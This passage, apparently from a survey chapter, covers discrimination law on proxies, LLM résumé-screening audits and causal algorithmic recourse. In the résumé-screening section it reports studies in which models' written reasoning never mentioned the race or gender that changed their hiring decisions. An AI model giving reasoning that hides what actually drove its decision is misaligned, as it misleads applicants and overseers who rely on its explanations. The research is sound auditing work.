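If the lender uses only zip code, the model based on time in a job is a less discriminatory alternative. Both features are real causes of repayment, so the legal result does not depend on finding that zip code is spurious. But a lender that has both features would rather use both, and a plaintiff would then have to argue that the lender can give up half of the model's explanatory power. Removing zip code leaves the model equally accurate only when zip code adds nothing to the other features.

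Leaving out zip code also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, because a model that used family wealth instead might be just as accurate and have a larger gap. Fagan therefore proposes comparing the models' total "proxy power", and suggests that lawmakers could cap it over time to deal with models whose accuracy differs.

Fagan's main example is a bank that predicts default from two features, a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. Once the bank adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their predictive power. The bank then finds that military service is unrelated to marital status but predicts default just as well. Fagan concedes that such a discovery is unlikely. With the example's numbers it is impossible, because marital status and military service would each fully determine who defaults, and two such features cannot be unrelated. An equally accurate alternative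 with a smaller gap between groups can exist only if the protected attribute does not fully determine the outcome.

Fagan thinks plaintiffs are best placed to search for the alternative, since the search is costly and defendants have little incentive to do it. But plaintiffs need access to data to test the model.

### Accurate predictors that the law bars

Lenders may not refuse credit because of marital status, even if it predicts risk accurately. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had required women to pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but held that the employer had discriminated by sex, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not live longer than the average man.

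Genes can cause illness as well as predict it. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility. Congress included diseases in a person's family in the definition of genetic information, so the act explicitly covers one obvious proxy. It does not cover life insurance, but Florida extended similar protection to that in 2020.

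In the path from gene to disease to medical costs, disease is a mediator. The 2008 act restricted the use of the gene but not of a disease that had already appeared in the insured person. The Affordable Care Act later barred insurers in the individual and small-group markets from basing premiums on health, but let them vary premiums by area. These rules reflect choices about who should pay for illness, and better evidence about causes would not change those choices.

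### Neutral criteria chosen to raise diversity

In the cases above, someone objects that a neutral criterion harms a protected group. The same reasoning can apply when an institution chooses a criterion to help one. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions. It allowed universities to consider how race had affected an applicant's life, for example if overcoming discrimination had given the applicant courage. But it warned universities against using indirect means to do what the ruling prohibited.

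The dissent listed criteria that universities could still use, including socioeconomic status, speaking several languages and whether an applicant's parents went to college. Fagan describes socioeconomic status as a mediator, because discrimination lowers it on average for African Americans. A university might value it as a sign of the obstacles an applicant has overcome, or use it only to change the racial composition of a class. The causal graph and the admitted students could be the same in both cases, but in the second case the university would not have chosen the criterion if it had been unrelated to race.

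A dispute over Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia raised this question just before the Harvard ruling. The school board reserved places for the top students at each middle school, and the share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73 to 54 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in May 2023. It found no intent to harm Asian American applicants, whose share of offers still exceeded their share of applications. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

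Attorney General Pam Bondi took a stricter position in a Justice Department memorandum to recipients of federal funding on July 29, 2025. It gives "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting as examples of neutral criteria that can function as proxies. It treats such criteria as unlawful if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. According to the law firm Cooley, in *US DOJ Memo Clarifies DEI Compliance for Federal Funding Recipients* (2025), the memorandum also covers criteria selected "because they correlate with" protected characteristics.

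The Washington State Office of Equity (2025) replied that the memorandum is non-binding and that agencies should not treat such criteria as stand-ins for prohibited practices. But the White House reproduced the passage on proxies in *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), so organisations that depend on federal money have a reason to take it seriously.

Read broadly, the wording about correlation could conflict with the search for less discriminatory alternatives, because a developer who picks the model with the smaller racial gap chooses its features partly for their relationship with race. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) makes a related constitutional argument in a 2026 proposal, which says that liability for unintended effects pushes organisations to consider race and balance outcomes between groups. A defender of the search could reply that the chosen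 model still applies the same formula to everyone. In 2015 the Supreme Court said that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to encourage diversity, but it has not decided how this applies to choosing between models.

### Federal and state rules in December 2026

Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. Whether people can bring such claims over credit and housing depends largely on what the statutes mean without the regulations.

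Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule on April 22, 2026 that removed the test, effective July 21. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B* quotes the bureau's reasons, which are that the act lacks the effects-based language found in other statutes and that the old regulation relied on legislative history.

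Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two fair housing organisations and two consultancies sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, arguing among other things that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to law (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The courts can interpret the act for themselves, so the rule may not settle whether the act allows impact claims.

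The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The Court required a causal link between the defendant's policy and the disparity, so a racial imbalance alone is not enough. On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed removing its regulation on such claims, including the rules on which side must prove what. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would then assess the claims without that guidance. On August 10, HUD added a proposal about recipients of its funding. Both were still proposals when HUD's comment period closed on October 9. An applicant who objects to the use of zip code therefore has a firmer basis for a disparate impact claim over a mortgage than over a car loan.

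Other agencies have changed their rules for organisations that receive federal funding. The Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its regulations on December 10, 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce regulations of this kind, so the changes mainly affect enforcement by the agencies.

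States can keep broader protections. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights law (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

California's regulations on automated employment decisions, which took effect on October 1, 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected basis. This definition is Tschantz's capacity element, and it doesn't require intent or a particular causal history. But an employer who uses a proxy is liable only if the system or criterion also discriminates, and the employer can raise any available defence. An Illinois law that took effect on January 1, 2026 is narrower. It bars employers who use AI in employment decisions from using zip codes as a proxy for protected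 classes.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar division but puts the boundary in a different place. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral criterion that puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified in this open-ended way, so whether using a proxy is lawful can depend on which category it falls into.

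The Court of Justice considered a geographic proxy in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, compared with under two metres elsewhere. The complainant was not Roma, but the practice affected her shop in the district. The court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, and that otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination.

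Insurers can lawfully use some features that correlate with sex. The court ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer use sex to set individual premiums. The European Commission advised that car insurers could still charge more for powerful engines, even if men drive more of those cars, because engine power is a risk factor in its own right. Prince and Schwarcz's strict test would also allow this if engine power predicts claims among drivers of the same sex.

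### Causal audits as evidence

Many of these rules depend on what caused a decision or a disparity, so causal analysis seems well suited to proving discrimination. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, argue that it matches the legal "but-for" test better than statistical fairness criteria do. They propose an audit that estimates how a person's outcome would change if their protected attribute were different, and they use mediation analysis to divide the effect by causal path.

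Their other audit compares the algorithm with the human decisions it replaced. It subtracts the attribute's total effect on past decisions from its total effect on the algorithm's predictions. If loan officers' scores had differed by 15 points between racial groups and the second lender's model produced a gap of 12.4, the model would have reduced the effect by 2.6 points. The comparison could help a court decide what harm the model added, but it would not show that the remaining 12.4-point gap was lawful.

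A sceptic could argue that courts rarely need a full causal graph and that the two sides would seldom agree on one. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a regression could help prove discrimination even if it omitted some measurable factors. The defendant can then argue that a missing factor explains the gap. This lets a court decide on incomplete evidence, whereas adding or removing one disputed arrow in a causal graph could change the estimate of a path-specific effect.

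Such disputes arise easily over mediators. Binkyte and colleagues describe the Berkeley admissions figures as confounding, although department choice is a mediator if sex affects where people apply. Lawyers face a similar problem in pay cases, where job rank is called a "tainted" variable if the employer's discrimination may have influenced promotions. The employer will want to compare men and women of the same rank, while the plaintiff will argue that this hides the discrimination.

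The reply is strongest against attempts to divide a racial gap in repayment among its social causes, and much weaker against experiments on the model itself. An auditor can change the zip code on an application, or run two models on the same applicants and compare their accuracy and racial gaps, without having to agree with the lender about how segregation affects income. These experiments are direct evidence for the disparity and alternative steps of an impact claim, but the plaintiff can run them only with access to the model and suitable data.

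## Experiments on language models that screen résumés

An auditor with access to a résumé screener can run the name-swapping experiment described earlier by submitting the same résumé under names that suggest different races or genders and comparing the decisions.

### Interview decisions in a realistic setting

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four open models whose activations they could edit. They used 111 résumés from information technology workers and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

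When the open models had little other context, their interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points between groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and the commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any of the realistic settings was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates or women over men.

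Meta's careers page includes passages about diversity, which might have explained the direction. But similar gaps remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

The racial gap in the Meta setting disappeared when the commercial models were asked to write brief reasoning before deciding. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning, so it did not reveal the bias. In a separate test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning again mentioned neither. For example, the model described about 20 years of mostly government and military experience as transferable when the candidate was named "Tamika Williams". It rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker",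 partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such cases in hiring, lending and university admissions. The search reports a concept only if changing it significantly shifts a model's decisions and the model's reasoning does not mention it.

Removing names does not prevent racial bias if other details reveal race. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates with ties to the historically Black colleges.

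### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to block the influence of race and gender inside the open models. They looked for a direction in each layer's activations that separates texts about Black and White people, and another for gender. To find these directions they used short synthetic scenarios instead of the résumés. The procedure for race in one layer is as follows:

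1. Average the activations across all the words in texts about each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that highly variable coordinates do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find each group's average position along u, and let b be the midpoint between them.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v along u until its position is b.

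In symbols, the new activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if the two groups average 4 and 10 along u, the midpoint is 7, so an activation at 9 moves back by 2. Its components at right angles to u stay the same. This intervention gives one internal variable the same value for every applicant. Setting the position to 0 would be simpler, but in this example 0 is far from both groups. In preliminary tests, zeroing the directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

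The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all cases, including the college test. The table shows how much the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and how it changed average interview rates in the realistic setting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
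|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting primarily to the correction of bias. For Gemma-3 12B, the edit must also have changed how the model judged candidates in general, because the average interview rate rose by 13.5 points, more than correcting bias could explain. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group to the other's rate would raise the average by only 6 points. Even if there were 12-point gaps for both race and gender, closing them this way would raise the average by at most 12 points.

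### Whether the college effect was about race

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige, region or academic focus as well as race. Their main evidence for race is that intervening on a race direction derived from unrelated texts also removed most of the college gap. The position along this direction therefore appears to be a mediator between the college and the decision, but it is still unclear what that position represents.

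Two facts support their interpretation. The scenarios conveyed race through names or explicit statements, so there is no obvious reason why the procedure would have picked up the prestige of colleges. If the models had been relying on prestige, they would probably have favoured Georgetown and Emory, which usually rank higher nationally, but they favoured the other two.

However, removing one direction also removes part of any direction that overlaps with it. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), if the cosine of the angle between two directions is ρ, removing one leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. If later layers read prestige along its own direction, removing the race direction with ρ = 0.6 would leave 64 percent of prestige's effect. Shrinking a gap from 6 points to 1 through prestige alone would require a ρ of about 0.91, a very large overlap. A smaller overlap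 might be enough in practice, because Karvonen and Marks edit every layer and each layer has its own direction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites earlier evidence that linear methods also remove information relevant to the task.

The race direction could also include social class from the start. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cautions that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race. Subtracting the average for one set of names from the average for another would capture all of these differences.

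The result is therefore good evidence that the college effect involves something that also separates Black from White names inside the model, most likely race. A stronger test would apply the same edit when comparing two predominantly White colleges that differ in prestige. If the edit left the gap between them unchanged, prestige would be a poor explanation for the original result. Even then, the direction might represent a college's association with Black students rather than anything about the candidate.

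### PopResume's division into qualifications and proxies

Paired résumés cannot show how much of the overall gap between men's and women's scores comes from differences in education or experience, because they hold both fixed. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) address this with 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They took combinations of gender, race, age, state and education from US census survey data and predicted years of experience from a second survey. They then drew first names based on gender and age, and surnames based on race, and used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools.

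Yu and colleagues had language models score résumés from 0 to 100. The models received the résumés as text, as images, or as images with a synthetic photo of the applicant. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format made 120 evaluation cases.

They divide the indirect effect of gender or race into two parts, one through qualifications and one through proxies. Education and experience count as qualifications, which an employer might defend as a business necessity, while name and state count as proxies. They acknowledge that these variables could be sorted differently.

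The size of each part can depend on whether qualifications or proxies change first. Suppose men would score 60 on average if their qualifications and proxies were both distributed as women's are. Restoring only men's own distribution of qualifications would raise the average to 64, restoring only that of proxies would raise it to 61, and restoring both would raise it to 68. Qualifications therefore add 4 points if they change first and 7 if they change second, while proxies add 1 if first and 4 if second. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 5.5 points for qualifications and 2.5 for proxies, adding up to the full 8 points. Shapley values use the same kind of average.

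They count an effect as present if its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. A case can fit more than one pattern.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, with no photo and no stated gender or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving no detectable total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
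| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

In one of the cancelling cases, where a Mistral model scored construction labourers, the direct effect of being male was −2.4 points and the indirect effect was +2.7. The counts do not measure the size of the effects, and one of the 49 direct effects is only 0.03 points on the 100-point scale.

### What a direct effect on a text résumé can mean

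Yu and colleagues interpret the 49 cases as direct discrimination. In their view, a model infers gender or race from details such as names or education and uses the inference in its score. But if the model infers gender or race from a name, the effect passes through the name, which makes it a proxy effect under their own definitions. Likewise, an effect of inferring them from education would be part of the effect through qualifications.

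When a résumé has no photo, an applicant's gender or race can affect the model's output only through what the résumé contains. If the analysis recorded everything in the résumé that differs with gender or race, their direct effect would be zero. A non-zero estimate therefore means either that the analysis lacks some of this information or that the estimate is wrong.

Résumé contents left out of the analysis are probably not the main reason. The rules for generating each résumé don't use gender or race to select schools, employers or job descriptions. The graduation year depends on age, but the analysis adjusts for age.

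The grouping of variables is a more likely reason. Yu and colleagues group seven education levels into three to make estimation more stable, which puts associate's and bachelor's degrees together, but the model receives the exact degree. Suppose the model scores a bachelor's degree 10 points higher than an associate's, and 90 percent of the women in this group have a bachelor's but only 80 percent of the men do. Men in the group then score 1 point lower on average. Because the analysis treats everyone in the group as equally educated, it reports a direct effect of −1, although the whole difference comes from qualifications.

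Names raise the same problem. The analysis labels a first name neutral if neither gender accounts for more than 75 percent of the people who have it. Among people with neutral names, men will still tend to have more masculine names than women, and the model may respond to the difference. If it does, gender acts as a proxy for the exact name or degree, as P did for the poorly measured M in the earlier regression.

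Estimation error could also distort the split between the direct and indirect effects. To separate them, Yu and colleagues have to estimate how men would score if their names and qualifications were distributed like women's. Few men have typically female names, so this estimate relies heavily on those who do. If the estimate is too high, the direct effect will be too high and the indirect effect too low by the same amount.

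Such errors would tend to give the direct and proxy effects opposite signs, and the published estimates have opposite signs in 33 of the 49 cases. For accountants' text résumés, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a direct effect of +5.3 points in favour of men and a proxy effect of −6.2, although the total effect is +1.1. If the direct effect actually comes from the exact names, the proxy effect is about −1. Real effects can also oppose each other, so opposite signs do not prove an error, but a text résumé leaves no route for a real direct effect.

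Adding a photo to a résumé can change the direct effect, because the photo shows the applicant's apparent gender and race and is not one of the recorded mediators. When Yu and colleagues added photos to résumés for construction labourers, InternVL2-8B's direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. The increase may be a real effect of the photos, though the generated images may also differ in hairstyle or glasses.

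The paper does not test whether its method recovers a bias of known size, but suggests this for future work. A simple first check would be to replace the language model with a formula that uses only exact education and years of experience. The method should then find no direct or proxy effect.

A researcher could measure the path through names directly, without estimating it, by replacing the name on each woman's résumé with one drawn from men of the same age and race and having the model score the résumé again. Replacing her education and experience in the same way would measure the path through qualifications.

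### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Audits of other models and tasks have found different groups at an advantage. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to interview the candidates in 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, whereas most later models favoured women.

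Karvonen and Marks found a bias in the same direction. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training after 2023 first reversed the older bias and later reduced it. But their sample has only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a general change between generations of models.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found a different pattern in Singapore. They wrote nameless résumés for 100 jobs and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. Including the neutral versions, there were 4,100 résumés. Across 18 models, the versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates did worst.

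When asked, the models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these details. This shows what Tschantz calls capacity, but it does not show that the models used ethnicity in their decisions. A robotics club might also suggest useful skills, so Tan and colleagues repeated the test on four models with résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that did not ask for a particular language. The Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points.

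The number of languages does not explain this, since the Caucasian versions listed three and most Chinese versions only two. But Mandarin could be an advantage in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Karvonen and Marks's edit could help to show whether the model treats Mandarin as a skill or as a sign of ethnicity. If the preference for Mandarin remained after removing an ethnicity direction found from names, the skill explanation would be more likely.

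Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model answered both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for men. Racial differences were less consistent. In the regular recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 but none were for Llama.

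The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. Men's résumés used words such as "decisive", while women's used words such as "empathetic". To separate the effects of name line and wording, Keita and colleagues tested four of the models on 300 résumés, each written with every combination of male or female name line and male- or female-associated wording. The male-associated wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name line had a detectable effect in only four of them, where it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. If men and women do describe themselves differently, wording is a mediator, and removing names would leave its effect in place.

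| Study | What differs between résumés | Model's task | Who tends to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names and pronouns, or college | Decide whether to interview | Black candidates and women |
| Gao and colleagues, models since 2024 | Names | Decide whether to interview | Black candidates and women, or neither group |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | Compare or score candidates | Chinese and Caucasian men |
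| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, affiliations and wording | Estimate a salary | Men; race varies by model |

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions. Keita and colleagues also point out that interview recommendations and salary estimates are different outputs, so their findings need not conflict with those of Karvonen and Marks. DeepSeek's models, for example, may favor women for interviews but men on salary. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 recommended women for interview 2.12 percentage points more often than men. Keita and colleagues found that a male name line raised a DeepSeek model's salary estimate by 1.47 percent when the model acted as a regular recruiter.

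One possible reason is that a salary estimate is partly a prediction about the labour market, where women earn less on average. A model could reproduce that gap in its estimates and still favour women when choosing whom to interview. But the two DeepSeek tests used different prompts and résumés, and possibly different versions of the model. Asking one model for both outputs on the same résumés would show whether changing only the task changes which gender the model favours.

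## Recourse: changing the score or changing the outcome

The résumé audits changed applications to learn how a model decides. A rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change to be accepted, and such advice is called recourse. An action that changes the score without changing the real outcome is called gaming, while one that changes the outcome is called improvement.

Suppose a lender uses a simple scorecard, with invented numbers:

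score = 0.5 × savings + 0.5 × accounts.

The lender accepts scores of 4 or more. An applicant with savings of 4 and two credit accounts scores 3. Opening a dummy account, which the applicant will never use, takes 1 unit of money and effort, while adding a unit of savings takes 3. Each unit of savings raises repayment by 0.8, measured on the same scale as the score. Dummy accounts do not affect repayment. The lender counts accounts because people who handle credit well tend to have more of them, which makes the number of accounts a spurious feature.

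### The nearest input that changes the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the standard form of recourse. A counterfactual explanation states that the decision would have changed if certain inputs had been different and the rest had stayed the same. For example, the lender might tell the applicant, "With four accounts, you would have been accepted."

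To find such a statement for an input x, the method looks for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d is a distance. The method raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies across people. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

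Savings and accounts have equal weights, so any two extra units bring the score to 4. The method chooses which to add based on how much each feature varies. If the deviation is 3 for savings and 1 for accounts, adding two units of savings is a distance of 2/3 and adding two accounts is a distance of 2, so the lender advises saving. If the deviations are swapped, it advises opening accounts. Neither distance measures the applicant's effort or the effect on repayment. If the method instead uses the applicant's costs as the distance, it recommends two dummy accounts, which cost 2 in total, over two units of savings, which cost 6.

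Wachter and colleagues note that their approach does not require knowing the causal structure of the world. This makes explanations easy to produce, and the lender does not have to reveal how its model works. But when an applicant acts on an explanation, changing one feature may change others.

### Counting downstream effects

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They look for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

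minimise cost(a) subject to h(x(a)) = accept.

Here h is the decision rule, and x(a) is what the person's features would be after action a and all its effects on other features. We compute x(a) by abduction, action and prediction, the three steps described earlier for counterfactuals.

In one of their examples, a lender requires an applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance to reach $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. A counterfactual explanation would be that they need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance.

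They also tested the method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, advice based on the nearest input was to wait six years, while the action requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, advice based on the nearest input required 39 percent more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on the formula for effort, which measures each change as a share of the feature's range.

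Now suppose that banks offer accounts to savers, so that each unit of savings brings half an additional account on average. A unit of savings then adds 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 to the score, so 4/3 units are enough, at a cost of 4 instead of 6. Advice that ignores such effects can also fail. If savers instead closed half an account for each unit they saved, saving two more units would raise the score only to 3.5.

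The lowest-cost action is still to open two dummy accounts, at a cost of 2. The method accounts for how the features affect one another, but it is designed only to change the decision. The number of accounts mediates the effect of savings on the score, but not the effect of savings on repayment.

### Requiring a better outcome

To rule out gaming, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, put the real outcome Y in the constraint:

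minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after a | do(a), x) ≥ q.

Y = 1 might mean that the borrower repays in full, and q is the required probability of success. Only actions on causes of Y can raise the probability of success, so the method never recommends dummy accounts.

The same researchers had proposed a stricter version in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) that required both the prediction and the outcome to improve. The two versions can lead to different advice. The table shows the applicant's options when having savings also leads to having accounts.

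| Action | Cost | New score | Change in repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two dummy accounts | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Save 1.25 units more | 3.75 | 3.94 | +1 |
| Save 4/3 units more | 4 | 4 | +1.07 |
| Save 2 units more | 6 | 4.5 | +1.6 |

If the only requirement is that repayment rise by at least 1, the cheapest action is to save 1.25 units more, but the lender's formula would still reject the applicant. Requiring acceptance as well raises the cost to 4. In the 2022 paper, König and colleagues argue against requiring acceptance, since it rules out a cheaper way to improve only because the model's prediction doesn't reflect the improvement. They would instead change the model to account for the applicant's earlier features and the action taken.

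With such a model, a high chance of improvement implies a high chance of acceptance. Suppose the average predicted probability after the action is q, and the lender accepts anyone whose prediction exceeds a threshold t. The share accepted is then at least (q − t)/(1 − t), because predictions are at most 1 for accepted people and at most t for the rest. With q = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the lender accepts at least 90 percent.

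They compared the three methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data, assuming correct causal knowledge. In one dataset, a model predicted programming skill from features like university degrees and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The two older methods advised people only to make their GitHub profiles look busier, such as by adding commits (recorded changes to code). The improvement-focused method advised getting a degree or more experience. In all three settings where gaming was possible and easy, the older methods improved the real outcome for almost nobody. Improving took more effort, but other models with similar accuracy were much more likely to accept people who had improved.

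### Why causal recourse comes without a guarantee

Advice about savings depends on what saving would do for this applicant, but the figure of half an account per unit is an average. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that even unlimited data may not reveal the individual effect.

A small example shows why. Suppose people with savings of 4 have either two or three accounts, equally often. When an experiment makes them save one unit more, they have either two or four, equally often. Two sets of structural equations fit these facts:

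- People with two accounts stay at two, and people with three move to four.
- People with two accounts move to four, and people with three drop to two.

The applicant has two accounts and saves one unit more. Under the first set of equations, the new score is 3.5 and the lender rejects the applicant again. Under the second, it is 4.5. No experiment could distinguish the two sets of equations, as with the two models of where applicants live in the zip code example.

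In general, recourse can therefore be guaranteed only if the true equations are known or the action affects no other feature. Opening dummy accounts meets the second condition because it changes nothing else on the form. In this example, the lender can promise an effect on the score only for this gaming action.

Karimi and colleagues offer two probabilistic substitutes. The first assumes that each feature equals an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over many functions that fit the data, giving a range of possible results for the individual. The second assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It averages over people who share the features that the action cannot affect, so it predicts the result for a group instead of an individual.

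In the example, people with savings of 4 who save one unit more score 4 on average, but half of them score 3.5 and fail. Both methods can therefore add a safety margin by requiring

average prediction ≥ 0.5 + k × standard deviation,

where 0.5 is the usual threshold for a predicted probability. A larger k makes the advice safer but more expensive. The table gives results for a simulated loan model with seven features and a logistic regression as the classifier. Costs are percentages of the features' ranges.

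| Basis for the advice | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of fitted linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The fitted linear equations did much better when the classifier was a random forest, with advice based on them working 94 percent of the time. Both substitutes still require the correct causal graph and no hidden confounders.

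### What retraining does to the advice

Even advice that works today may fail if many people follow it. Suppose the lender's score was accurate on average before anyone gamed it. Among applicants with savings of 4, those with four accounts repaid 4 and those with two repaid 3. Then enough of the applicants with two accounts open two dummy accounts to make up half of the group with savings of 4 and four accounts. Average repayment in this group falls to 3.5. An accurate retrained model will reject the whole group, including people whose four accounts are genuine.

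Someone who improved by saving 4/3 units more has an expected repayment of about 4.07, so their new score is roughly right. Gaming, by contrast, weakens the link between accounts and repayment, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change the data they are later tested on. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) apply it to recourse in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call advice performatively valid if people who follow it and would then have been accepted by the original model are also accepted by the best model retrained after others have followed it. They prove that, without unobserved confounders, advice can fail this test only if the action changes an effect of the outcome, or if who acts and how depends on such an effect.

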